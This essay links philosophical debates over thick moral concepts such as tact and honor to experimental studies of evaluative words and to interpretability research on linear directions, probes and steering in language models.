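Väyrynen objects that shapelessness, even if real, has little to do with evaluation. A list of cruel acts may not help us recognize the next one unless we understand *cruel*, but the same is true of *horse*, *red* and *painful*, which nobody has managed to define in independent terms. It may also be true of biologists' terms for body structures. Knocking out a gene may not affect an animal's development, because other genes do the same job, while removing a small group of cells can disrupt it badly. The structures that one term covers may therefore have no common pattern at a lower level. None of these words is evaluative. Väyrynen concludes that Little's examples show at most that we cannot pick out cruel acts without the concept of cruelty, and that this limitation is not special to ethics.

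Some of the apparent disorder also comes from changes of context. An old redwood and an old bumblebee are very different ages, but the standard for *old* is simple once we know which one we are discussing. On Väyrynen's account, context likewise determines how much of other people's happiness someone may sacrifice for her own before she counts as *selfish*, and an outsider can understand that threshold without using the word. Even the use of *a good philosopher* becomes predictable once a hiring committee has decided how much weight to give clarity, originality and rigor.

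Nobody thinks a language model cannot have a direction for horses just because *horse* is hard to define, so we should not expect a search for a *tactful* direction to fail just because tact is hard to define. But Väyrynen's treatment of context works best where somebody fixes the standard, as when a committee writes down how much weight it gives each consideration. In Pitt-Rivers's Andalusian town, people argued over the standard itself, and the weight they gave each consideration might differ from one family to the next.

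### Whether learning requires a pattern

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith start from the way descriptive information changes our moral judgments. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she did wrong. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we decide she was right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first view.

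*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) reports their main argument. We have finite minds and learn a concept from a finite number of examples, yet we can apply it to cases we have never met. They think the best explanation is that the examples have something in common and we have picked it up. If right acts had no pattern at the descriptive level, it would be incredible that we all applied *right* so consistently.

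Wittgenstein's remarks about games look like a counterexample, since he thought games have only overlapping resemblances. Chess and poker are both competitive, poker and patience both use cards, and patience and throwing a ball against a wall are both done alone. No single feature is common to all four. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all four share the feature of being competitive *or* using cards *or* being solitary. They would say the same about moral concepts.

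Tsu gives four reasons for doubting that learners need a shared feature:

- If the shared feature is too complicated for anyone to state, Jackson, Pettit and Smith owe us an account of how people learn it.
- The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than a penguin, which suggests that they learn the features of typical birds and not a feature that all birds share.
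- People reason with defaults. We assume that Tweety the bird can fly until we hear that Tweety is a penguin.
- What unites the cases may be the way a community responds to them. Tsu describes a grown man who puts on bright clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer sees filial piety. A foreigner could watch several performances, notice what they have in common, and still have no idea why anyone calls them pious.

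Tsu also points out that we use *jade* for two minerals with different structures and chemistry, and that whether they count as similar depends on how we measure similarity. Tsu calls this a limited defense because it doesn't rule out a shared pattern.

The objections work better against a shared definition than against patterns in general, because prototypes and defaults are also regularities that a finite learner can pick up from examples. A language model with a fixed number of weights must use some regularity in its input to classify new cases correctly. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument does not require that regularity to be short, descriptive or linear.

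### Guarini's networks

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles. The philosopher Marcello Guarini raised doubts about this in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, using small networks that classify moral cases.

A later set of simulations used 59 training cases and 267 test cases. In each case, Jack or Jill killed the other or allowed the other to die, with a motive or consequence such as revenge, self-defense or the suffering of many innocents. The network received each case one phrase at a time, and Guarini trained it to output 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. It had 24 hidden units, so each case became a point in a 24-dimensional space, a tiny version of a language model's activation space.

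Guarini's network learned to arrange cases by similarity, although its training did not specify which ones were similar. Its representations of the cases varied most along an axis that separated permissible from impermissible acts. Killing, revenge and harm to innocents generally moved a case toward one end, while self-defense and the relief of extreme suffering moved it toward the other.

The network classified all 37 cases of killing to escape an imposed burden as impermissible. Yet when Guarini measured where such a case lay in the hidden space, allowing for the spread of each group, it was closer to the permissible cases. To find out why, Guarini tested the parts separately. The network classified killing alone, which was not in its training data, as impermissible. When Guarini replaced "kills" with a blank and kept the escape from the burden, the network classified the case as permissible.

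Guarini inferred that each feature's influence kept the same direction but varied in strength. Killing always counted against an act and escaping the burden always counted for it, but their relative weight differed between the hidden units and the output. Rules that fix the direction of a feature's influence but not its strength are called contributory standards. Guarini thought they explained the arrangement of the cases better than Dancy's holism did.

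The result is some evidence that a network can organize moral cases by separable features, but it is weak evidence about thick concepts. Guarini chose the inputs, and phrases such as "innocents" and "self-defense" already pick out what matters morally. Guarini also supplied the verdicts, so the network could only recover whatever regularity they contained, and *permissible* is a thin concept. The odd case is probably the more useful finding for work on larger models, because it shows that a case can sit near one group in activation space while the network classifies it with the other.

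### Three readings in activation space

These positions suggest three things a researcher might find when looking for *tactful* in a model. *Tactful* could be represented as the sum of an evaluative and a descriptive direction, it could have a direction of its own, or it could have no fixed direction. The philosophers were writing about concepts, not activations, so the match is only approximate.

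**A sum.** Suppose that a researcher already has a direction **e** for good versus bad and a direction **t** for concern about feelings, and that the two are perpendicular. A probe then gives her a direction **w** for *tactful*. If the concept is a sum, there should be two numbers α and β such that:

**w** = α**e** + β**t**

In three dimensions, let **e** = (1, 0, 0) and **t** = (0, 1, 0). The direction **w** = (0.6, 0.8, 0) fits the equation exactly. The direction (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) contains **e** and **t** in the same proportions, but it also has a remainder of 0.6 along the third axis, which accounts for 36 percent of its squared length. A remainder near zero for *tactful*, *cruel* and many other thick concepts would favor this reading. The researcher must choose a few descriptive directions beforehand, because with 4,096 independent directions she could write any vector in Llama 2 7B as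 an exact sum.

Even a perfect fit would not confirm the two-component analysis, because adding two directions does not capture the idea that a tactful act is good in virtue of its concern about feelings. With **w** = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which weights goodness by 0.6 and concern about feelings by 0.8, a kind word that scores 2 on both gets 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8 for tact. Pulling a stranger out of a river might score 6 for goodness and 0 for concern about feelings, which gives 3.6 and makes the rescue more tactful than the kind word. A smaller weight on goodness would correct this pair, but enough goodness from any source would still make up for a lack of concern about feelings. The doctor's lucky lie would also get a high score.

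**A direction of its own.** In this case, the remainder is large and has some function in the model. The researcher could subtract the **e** and **t** parts from **w** and test the remainder on pairs of acts that are equally good and equally considerate, only one of which is tactful. If the remainder distinguished the tactful acts, and steering with it made the model's characters more tactful without making them nicer in general, that would favor irreducible thickness. It would not be conclusive, because the remainder might be a descriptive feature she had overlooked, such as indirectness. Elstein and Hurka would also expect a remainder, because their analysis leaves the good-making properties open. Experiments on how people use thick words, and measurements of how much moral directions have in common, may show how large a remainder to expect.

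If *tactful* has no fixed direction, a probe trained on dinner parties would work at dinner parties but fail in hospitals, and one trained on hospitals would find a different direction. The difference would have to be larger than that between probes trained on separate samples of dinner parties. If *tactful* behaves like *old*, the direction stays the same and only the threshold moves. If it behaves like *a good philosopher*, the direction turns as the weights on clarity, originality and the other relevant qualities change, but it stays within the small space those qualities span. A particularist would expect the changes to follow no such pattern.

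Particularism does not by itself rule out a fixed direction for the verdict. Fighting keeps Paolo's honor against an equal and loses it against an inferior, while silence does the reverse, which is what holists predict. No weighted sum of the two facts can sort these four cases. Score fighting as 1 and silence as 0, and score an inferior opponent as 1 and an equal as 0. Honor is kept when the total is above some threshold c:

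- Fighting an equal keeps honor, so the weight on fighting is above c.
- Ignoring an inferior keeps honor, so the weight on rank is above c.
- Ignoring an equal scores 0 and loses honor, so c is at least 0.
- Fighting an inferior scores the sum of both weights, which is above 2c and therefore above c. But it should lose honor.

A network with more than one layer can combine features before it represents the verdict. A probe could therefore fail at an early layer and succeed at a later one, even though the value of the feature "he fights" varies.

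### Why a working probe does not refute shapelessness

Even if a probe for *tactful* worked on new cases in every setting, McDowell could still be right that the concept is shapeless, because shapelessness rules out only a non-evaluative pattern common to tactful acts. Roberts says that the concept still has an evaluative shape, since all tactful acts are tactful. A language model learns from text in which people praise, blame, apologize and take offense, so its activations may encode those evaluations. If so, the probe would be detecting an evaluative pattern.

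Removing evaluative words from the test sentences would not separate evaluation from description. "He said nothing when they called him a cheat" contains no verdict on the silent man, but a model trained on novels may represent him as a coward by the end of the sentence. For a fairer test, a researcher would have to predict the verdict only from descriptive features she could specify without the concept, such as who spoke, how loudly and who was listening.

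A model that always gave the right verdict would show that a finite system can reproduce the judgments, but it wouldn't settle whether the concept is shapeless. One could object that activations are just numbers and that the model's weights define a mechanical procedure from text to verdict, which seems to be the complicated pattern that Jackson, Pettit and Smith believed in. However, Väyrynen defines shapelessness as the lack of a real non-evaluative similarity that we can understand independently of the concept, and billions of weights fitted to human verdicts hardly provide one. The cases may be alike only in how people respond to them, as in Tsu's example of filial piety. A failed probe would be equally inconclusive about shapelessness, since the researcher might have chosen the wrong labels, as happened at first with the Othello model.

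### Williams's observer

McDowell's outsider sees only the descriptive features of each case. Williams's observer can also imagine holding the community's values, though he does not share them, so his success is no counterexample to McDowell's third step.

Williams also imagined a "hypertraditional" society, as uniform and unreflective as possible, whose members use only thick concepts. If they have no words for *good* and *bad* in general, it is hard to see how their thick concepts could contain those ideas as parts. Williams thought that a member who asked whether the society's way of life was right might lose the old concepts, along with whatever she had known by using them. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions this, since she might keep a concept but give it a new point, or stop using it. The observer's position suggests that this doubt is justified, because he can use the society's concept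 to predict its members' judgments and also ask whether those judgments are any good.

A system trained on text has much more evidence than McDowell's outsider, because it gets the insiders' verdicts along with their reasons, quarrels and excuses, as well as the writings of people who reject the concept. Many of those who reject it avoid its vocabulary. People who object to *chaste*, for example, are reluctant to say even that someone isn't chaste. Direct uses of such a word may therefore come disproportionately from people who accept the concept, while critics mostly mention the word to attack it. In principle, this is enough for a system to predict usage as the observer does.

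It also affects which evaluative direction belongs in the sum. To predict what Carolina gentlemen would say about a refused duel, a model needs to represent what they would commend, and a direction for positive sentiment taken from modern film reviews may not do that. Even if *honorable* is not a sum of facts and general positivity, it might still be a sum of facts and a particular group's approval. Researchers could check by ablating the general direction for good and bad. If the model still predicted correctly whom Wilson's readers would post, it would represent their approval separately from that direction.

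## How people use thick words compared with positive and negative words

If *tactful* were just a positive word with a description attached, people should treat it much like any other positive descriptive word. Experiments can test this without looking inside a model. The usual measure is valence, or how positive or negative a word is. *In the Thick of It* (Colombo and Cassani, 2024) describes valence as the degree of pleasantness or unpleasantness that a word elicits.

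Valence differs from evaluation. Most people find both *sunny* and *honest* pleasant, but only *honest* normally expresses approval of someone. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023), in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, point out that a standard sentiment dictionary scores both words at +0.76 on a scale from −1 to +1, and both *moldy* and *rude* at −0.71. It remains to be seen whether people use such words differently in practice.

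### Taking the evaluation back

Philosophers who think evaluation and description can be separated disagree about how thick words combine them. Some hold that *rude* partly means "bad", just as *bachelor* partly means "unmarried". Others hold that the evaluation is a conversational implicature, which listeners infer as a guest might infer from "There is the door" that the host wants him to leave.

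The philosopher Paul Grice's cancellability test relies on the fact that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself. For example, she can say "There is the door" and add that she isn't asking anyone to go. But if she calls Tom a bachelor and adds that she isn't saying he is unmarried, she contradicts herself.

Willemsen and Reuter's *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive* (2021) applied the test to six positive and six negative adjectives, including *compassionate* and *cruel*, *courageous* and *cowardly*, and *friendly* and *rude*. A typical sentence was "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy." Other versions described Amy's behavior last week instead of her character. For comparison, some participants read canceled implicatures (for example, a speaker says that Zoe ate some of the cookies but denies implying that she left any).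 Others read canceled entailments (for example, a speaker calls something a couch but denies saying that it is furniture). The 779 native English speakers each saw only one kind of sentence and rated from 1 to 9 whether the speaker contradicted herself.

| What the speaker takes back | Mean contradiction rating |
|---|---|
| An implicature that depends on the setting ("There is the door") | 2.70 |
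| An implicature that holds in most settings ("some of the cookies") | 3.04 |
| The evaluation in a positive word, about behavior | 5.98 |
| The evaluation in a positive word, about character | 6.22 |
| The evaluation in a negative word, about character | 7.21 |
| The evaluation in a negative word, about behavior | 7.29 |
| An entailment ("couch") | 7.33 |

Positive and negative thick words together averaged 6.64 for behavior and 6.72 for character. People found the evaluation slightly easier to take back than an entailment and much harder to take back than an implicature. Both differences were statistically significant, so neither theory predicted the result exactly. But one of the four entailments, about a lake, scored only 6.10, below the average for thick words.

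The result counts against the idea that listeners work out the evaluation each time from the conversation. It doesn't settle whether evaluation can be separated from description. As Willemsen and Reuter acknowledge, someone who thinks the two are inseparable would also expect the evaluation to be hard to cancel. Someone who thinks that *rude* presupposes a negative evaluation would expect the same.

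### The polarity effect

The table also shows that people found it about as contradictory to take back the evaluation in a negative word as to take back an entailment, but less contradictory to take back the evaluation in a positive word. No theory of thick concepts had predicted this polarity effect, which appeared in every pair of adjectives. *The polarity effect of evaluative language* (Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter, 2022) found it again with other sentence forms, and even with *good* and *bad*. The last result is odd, since it is hard to see what *good* could still mean once the speaker has withdrawn the positive evaluation.

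One explanation is that people can easily imagine someone being too honest but not someone being cruel in a good way. This should matter less for a person's character than for a single act, since honesty as a trait does good more often than harm. However, the effect appeared for both character and single acts.

In *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) proposed that whether a thick word can be used neutrally depends on what we expect of people. We expect a minimum of honesty and friendliness, so we can call someone friendly just to say that he met that minimum. We don't expect any minimum of cruelty, so *cruel* has no such neutral use.

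They tested this in three experiments. In the first, 700 participants rated statements in which a speaker called Tom's behavior courageous, for example, and then denied saying anything positive or negative about it, adding "I mean this in a fully neutral way." Positive thick words averaged 4.90, close to the middle of the scale, but few people chose a middle rating, and the most common answers were 1 and 9. The average therefore combines two groups, one that accepted the neutral use and one that saw a clear contradiction.

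The second experiment confirmed that behavior described with negative words departs further from what people expect. In the third, Eric says "Good morning" to his colleague Andrew in a hallway. Andrew returns the greeting in one version, and in the other he smiles and wishes Eric luck with a presentation. A third colleague then calls what Andrew did "friendly". Participants thought the word expressed more praise in the second version, and the odds of choosing the exact neutral point were 4.6 times higher in the first. Andrew also does more in the second version, so Willemsen and colleagues could not rule out that participants were responding to how much he did rather than to their expectations.

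If the explanation is right, *friendly* has no fixed amount of praise that a researcher could add to its description. The amount depends on what people expect of the person being described, and under a code of honor this varies with rank and role. *Courageous* and *cowardly* may also not be symmetrical opposites. A researcher who obtains a direction by subtracting the average activation for negative words from the average for positive ones would be mixing fairly constant condemnation with praise that is present only in some contexts.

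### "Truly honest" and "truly sunny"

Outside experiments, people rarely take back their evaluations, so Reuter and colleagues looked for a sign of evaluation in ordinary text. They noticed that "truly honest" sounds natural and "truly sunny" doesn't. They counted how often *truly* and *really* come before each of 45 adjectives in a large corpus of American English. To give the two modifiers equal weight, they divided each adjective's rate for each modifier by the average rate for all 45, then averaged the two results.

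For every thousand uses of *honest*, the corpus has 1.34 of "truly honest" and 3.88 of "really honest". The averages for all the adjectives are about 0.84 and 5.60, so the score for *honest* is:

(1.34/0.84 + 3.88/5.60) / 2 ≈ 1.1

*Sunny* scores only 0.2, despite having the same valence. People's tendency to intensify evaluative words does not fully explain the difference. *Very* modifies *narrow* about as often as it modifies *rude*, and how often *very* modifies a word did not correlate with the word's score.

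A simple statistical model used this score to separate evaluative adjectives from the rest with 90.7 percent accuracy, compared with 55.8 percent for always guessing the larger group. Its four errors were classifying *cruel* and *friendly* as non-evaluative and *rich* and *loud* as evaluative. The sample was small, and the researchers had grouped the adjectives partly by intuition.

The score measures how evaluative a word is, not how thick it is. Thin words such as *good* and *awful* had the highest average score, 2.31, while moral thick words averaged 0.99. When Reuter and colleagues had the model sort words into five groups instead of two, its accuracy fell to 53.5 percent, and it put most of the thin words among nonmoral thick words like *boring* and *delicious*. A direction in a language model's activation space that tracked this score would distinguish *honest* from *sunny*, but it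 would not show that *honest* is more descriptive than *good*.

People tend to join adjectives of similar valence with "and", as in "generous and friendly". Baumgartner (2022), in *Why are reckless socks not (more of) a thing?*, tried to use this tendency to find evaluative words. In Reddit comments containing such pairs, he used the sentiment score of one adjective to predict whether the other was evaluative. His two classifiers were right 62.5 and 61.2 percent of the time, compared with 56.8 percent for always guessing the more common class. These figures can't be compared directly with the 90.7 percent, because he classified single sentences, which contain much less evidence than a count over a whole corpus.

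Valence separated moral thick words from plain descriptions like *wooden* with about 67 percent accuracy, and from words like *sunny* and *homeless* with about 60 percent. The second comparison is harder because both groups have strong valence, but only the thick words express an evaluation. Baumgartner concluded that sentiment scores are relevant but "do not tell the whole story".

He also found that adjectives describing people, animals or plants were more likely to be evaluative than adjectives describing objects. A classifier that seems to detect moral evaluation could therefore be partly detecting whether the sentence is about a person.

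### Words matched for valence

A more direct test compares thick words with descriptive words that people find equally pleasant or unpleasant. Matteo Colombo and Giovanni Cassani did this for English, Dutch and Italian in *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026). Besides the cancellability task, they used a Cloze task, in which people fill in a word missing from a sentence, and free-association data, which record the words that a cue brings to mind. The thick words still behaved differently from the carefully matched descriptive words. Colombo and Cassani concluded that valence alone can't explain what is distinctive about thick words.

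Four years earlier, Colombo and Cassani had stressed the opposite point. In *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* (2022), both a thick word's valence and the words it appears with in large collections of text reliably predicted how it did in the cancellability and Cloze tasks. They gave a key role to automatic positive and negative associations, which people presumably acquire by encountering the same words together within a shared culture.

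The two findings are compatible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *v* is the strength of a word's valence from 0 to 1, and that people rate the contradiction in taking back its positive or negative side as 2 + 4*v* for descriptive words and 4 + 4*v* for thick words. A thick word with *v* = 0.8 scores 7.2 and one with *v* = 0.4 scores 5.6, so valence predicts the ratings of thick words perfectly. But a descriptive word with *v* = 0.8 scores 5.2, two points below the thick word with the same valence. Valence can therefore explain much of the variation among thick words without explaining any of the gap between thick and descriptive ones. The 2022 result also didn't depend on valence alone, because the words that appear near a word give a good deal of information about its meaning besides whether it is pleasant.

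The explanation did change. If people use descriptive words differently from thick words even when both have equally strong positive or negative associations, those associations can't be all that connects a thick word's description to its evaluation.

The 2026 study is harder to reconcile with the polarity effect, because it found no reliable difference between positive and negative thick words. Willemsen and colleagues tested only native English speakers, from six countries, and warned that the effect might not hold in other languages or under other social norms. The effect may also be specific to taking back an evaluation, so it might not appear in free associations. For now, the claim that thick words differ from other words of the same valence has broader support than the claim that positive and negative thick words work differently.

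### What this implies for a valence direction

A direction that represented only valence would give *honest* and *sunny* the same projection. But a language model must distinguish them to predict ordinary text. For example, relative to how common each word is, "truly" comes before *honest* about eight times as often as before *sunny*. So we should not expect a valence direction alone to represent thickness. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) reports that valence directions are very similar in semantic models of English, Polish and French. They are therefore also unlikely to capture what is specific to one society's thick concepts.

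Thick concepts may not be irreducibly thick. When a researcher subtracts the valence part from a direction for *tactful*, some of what remains may be a general signal that the word expresses approval or disapproval. *Rude* and *honest* would share this signal, while *sunny* would lack it. This is fairly plausible because the 2026 study found that moral, epistemic and aesthetic thick words behave alike. But such a signal would mark a word only as evaluative, so the model would still need other information to distinguish tact from courage.

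All of this evidence comes from ordinary European words, mostly adjectives. Willemsen and Reuter left out words connected with religion and sexual morality because people do not widely share the evaluations they convey. This made the experiment cleaner but excluded words like *chaste*, which are closer to honor than *friendly* is. Of the words they tested, *honest* and *courageous* are probably the closest to honor. When these words described behavior, people found their evaluations the easiest of all to take back (5.12 and 5.38).

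A speaker can use *dishonored* to report other people's judgment without sharing it, which is mostly not true of *rude*. An opponent of dueling could say without contradiction that a man was dishonored by refusing to fight and that she was not criticizing him, because she would be reporting his neighbors' judgment. A low contradiction rating would then show that the evaluation was other people's, not that it was weak. The test would need a different form for *mianzi*, which is a noun for something that people have, lose and give to one another. An experimenter would have to ask whether a speaker can, without contradiction, say that a man lost *mianzi* at a banquet and deny that anyone there thought less of him.

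## Sentiment as the standard case of a linear concept

Positive versus negative is the evaluative distinction with the best evidence for a linear direction, although valence can't distinguish *honest* from *sunny*. How researchers found that direction, and why it was easy to find, gives some idea of what searching for a direction for honor or face would involve.

### What the hypothesis says

The linear representation hypothesis has a strong and a weak form, a distinction Lee and colleagues credit to Smith (2024). In the strong form, a network represents every feature it uses as a direction. Researchers have found counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. In the weak form, a network represents some features as directions. This is much harder to refute, because a defender can reply that any feature that fails the test was never one of the "some". The findings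 on sentiment support the weak form, but they aren't direct evidence about honor.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three things that "represented as a direction" can mean, even for a single concept. The same vector difference might separate all pairs of words that differ only in the concept, a linear probe might measure the concept, or adding a vector might change it.

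They treat a concept as anything that can vary while everything else stays the same, and they define it by counterfactual pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". At its last layer, a language model has a vector **λ** for the text so far and a vector **γ** for each word that could come next. The probability of a word is proportional to e raised to the power **λ · γ**. The concept has a direction **g** if every pair differs by a positive multiple of it:

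**γ**(queen) − **γ**(king) = c**g**, with c > 0

The connection with probes follows in one line:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = **λ** · (**γ**(queen) − **γ**(king)) = c(**λ · g**)

So a projection on **g** gives the odds of the female word over the male one. Park and colleagues proved a matching result for steering. Adding the right vector to **λ** raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king", because sex and capitalization can vary independently.

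Training doesn't determine which concepts are perpendicular. The word differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if we double the first entry of every word vector and halve the first entry of every text vector, they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6, while the model's predictions stay exactly the same. Park and colleagues addressed this by measuring angles in a way that makes independent concepts perpendicular. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of linear hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same.

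Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B. Most were grammatical, such as plurals and verb endings, but they also included male versus female and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, word pairs that differed in the concept lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. Adding the male-to-female vector to the model's representation of "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen".

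The method works only for concepts that pairs of single tokens can express. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) objects that truthfulness has no such pair, and that one pair can fit several concepts. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the formal version to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal.

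Honor has an obvious pair in "honorable" and "dishonorable", but those words also differ in valence. Honor also probably can't vary on its own, because to change whether a man is dishonored, we have to change what he did, who challenged him or whose rules apply.

### Why a model might use directions

One reason is that a neuron begins by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a linear feature in a single step. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) quotes this explanation from Elhage and colleagues, whose 2022 paper made the hypothesis popular.

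Training may also favor directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified model in which a text settles some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. If the odds of female over male are the same for royalty as for commoners, the vector of any text that leaves sex open must have the same dot product with "queen" minus "king" as with "woman" minus "man". The two differences must therefore coincide within the space that these texts' vectors span. The paper also shows, for a simplified part of the training problem, that gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps) aligns the differences even when the odds don't match. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) offers further support for linearity through a separate proof about next-word prediction.

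The matching-odds argument fits honor badly because the odds that silence dishonors a man depend on his rank. The gradient-descent argument doesn't need matching odds, but the simplified model assumes that the next word reveals the value of every concept. That assumption is reasonable for "queen" but much less so for a man's standing among his neighbors.

Lee and colleagues also point out that the proofs by Park's and Jiang's teams cover only the last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why. They describe work by Merullo and colleagues, which found that models represented a relation linearly when the related words often appeared together in the training data, as countries and their capitals do, but not when they appeared together less often, as companies and their chief executives do. Earlier work had found that models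 learned both relations well. A model might therefore handle *mianzi* competently and still have no direction for it.

### How many features fit

A model with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more if they are allowed to overlap slightly. Garg and colleagues worked out how many more. They write an activation vector **h** as a sum in which each feature i adds its own vector **a**ᵢ, multiplied by zᵢ, the strength of the feature in the text. A probe **b**ᵢ then reads

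**b**ᵢ **· h** = zᵢ(**b**ᵢ **· a**ᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(**b**ᵢ **· a**ⱼ) over all other features j

The last part, interference from other features, has to stay small. Suppose there are m features, at most k of them are present in any one text, and every probe must be accurate to within a fixed error. Up to a constant factor, k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. If the model could read the features nonlinearly, k log(m/k) would be enough. Linearly stored features therefore need more dimensions if a linear probe has to be able to read them.

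Extra features take up little room because k² log m grows only logarithmically with their total number, m. Going from a thousand features to a million doubles it, while doubling k, the number present at once, quadruples it. Lack of room is therefore a poor reason to doubt that a model has a direction for honor, or even separate directions for honor in Carolina and in the British Navy, though training may not produce them. A scene in which rank, role, audience and local rules all matter may still be harder to read linearly than a one-line film review, because more features are present at once.

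The vector used to read a feature can also differ from the vector that represents it. Suppose that "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activations and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). These vectors overlap, but the probe (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". Steering with that probe vector would also push the model away from "happy".

### Four operations on one example

In a hypothetical model with a two-dimensional activation space, two positive reviews produce the vectors (4, 3) and (2, 5), and two negative reviews produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A lukewarm review produces **h** = (1, 2).

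For the difference in means, we subtract the average negative vector **m₋** from the average positive vector **m₊** and divide by the length of the result:

**v** = (**m₊** − **m₋**) / |**m₊** − **m₋**| = ((3, 4) − (0, 0)) / 5 = (0.6, 0.8)

The lukewarm review has a projection of 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, a little below the midpoint between the positive average of 5 and the negative average of 0.

A logistic probe is a linear probe that turns its weighted sum into a probability, using learned weights **w** and a learned constant b:

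P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w · h** + b))

Here training would push **w** toward the direction (1, 1), because each positive review's entries add up to 7 and each negative review's add up to 0. With **w** = (1, 1) and b = −3.5, the lukewarm review gets a probability of 0.38. The cosine between **w** and **v** is 0.99, so the two methods give nearly the same direction.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction. With α = 2,

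**h** + α**v** = (1, 2) + (1.2, 1.6) = (2.2, 3.6)

and the probe's probability rises from 0.38 to 0.91. Ablation subtracts the part of **h** that lies along **v**:

**h** − (**h · v**)**v** = (1, 2) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24)

Setting the projection to 0 gives a probability of 0.03, so the review looks strongly negative instead of neutral, because the negative reviews have an average projection of 0. A researcher can avoid this problem by setting the projection to its overall average, here 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.48. In a real experiment, she would pass the altered vector to the later layers and see what the model writes.

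### The 2023 experiments on sentiment

The idea that evaluation is a main dimension of meaning is much older than language models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, traces it to Charles Osgood's 1950s studies of how people rate words. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a single "sentiment neuron" in a network they had trained only to predict the next byte of text.

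Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote movie reviews from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb were either both positive or both negative.

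*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* extracted the sentiment direction in five ways, including the difference in means, a logistic probe and a clustering method that never saw the labels. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the directions from the difference in means and the logistic probe had a cosine of 0.99. The lowest cosine between the directions from any two methods was 0.73, and none of the directions had a cosine above 0.03 with a random direction. The clustering method needed only 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives. A direction found in the same way in a Pythia model picked out positive and negative passages in the opening of *Harry Potter* in French.

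A word's projection onto the direction also depended on context. In phrases such as "You never fail", the projection at "fail" started negative and became positive in later layers. On 27 examples of negation, the projection reversed in 78 to 100 percent of cases, depending on which of the five directions was used.

To test whether the model used the direction, Tigges and colleagues ran it on two texts with opposite sentiment. They replaced the activations' projection onto the direction in one run with the projection from the other, left the perpendicular components unchanged, and checked whether the model's prediction flipped. They used the template and 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains one-sentence film reviews that people had labeled. The results are for Pythia 1.4B, at the best layer for each method.

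| How they found the direction | Verdicts flipped, template | Verdicts flipped, real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to change the output | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

The model clearly used something along these directions. All the directions came from the template, but those found by the simple methods worked much less well on real reviews than on the template. Tigges and colleagues warn that the method that did best can overfit to a dataset.

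In another test, they took reviews that Pythia 2.8B had classified correctly and ablated the direction at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100 to 62 percent. Guessing would get 50 percent, so the model lost 76 percent of its advantage over chance. Ablating random directions changed the results by less than 1 percent.

Much of this information was at commas rather than at the emotional words. Ablating the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the total loss. Tigges and colleagues called this pattern summarization, because the model gathers the sentiment of a phrase at a later token that has no sentiment of its own. They also used stories in which John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. To predict how John feels, the model used information at the comma after the phrase about his view of parties and copied information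 to the second mention of his name. Changing only the activations at the commas reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 37 percent, about as much as changing those at the phrases.

Researchers looking for honor should therefore measure at other words as well as at the word "honor". If a model represents Paolo's standing as a direction, it may be easiest to find at his name, some sentences after the insult.

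Tigges and colleagues were unsure whether they had found one universal sentiment direction or only what several more specific directions have in common. Later work suggests both descriptions are partly right.

### What has held up since

The valence direction also appears in much larger models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories about that emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. The axis along which the resulting vectors varied most correlated with human ratings of pleasantness (r = 0.81). Steering the model toward "blissful" made it prefer an activity more often, and steering it toward "hostile" had the opposite effect.

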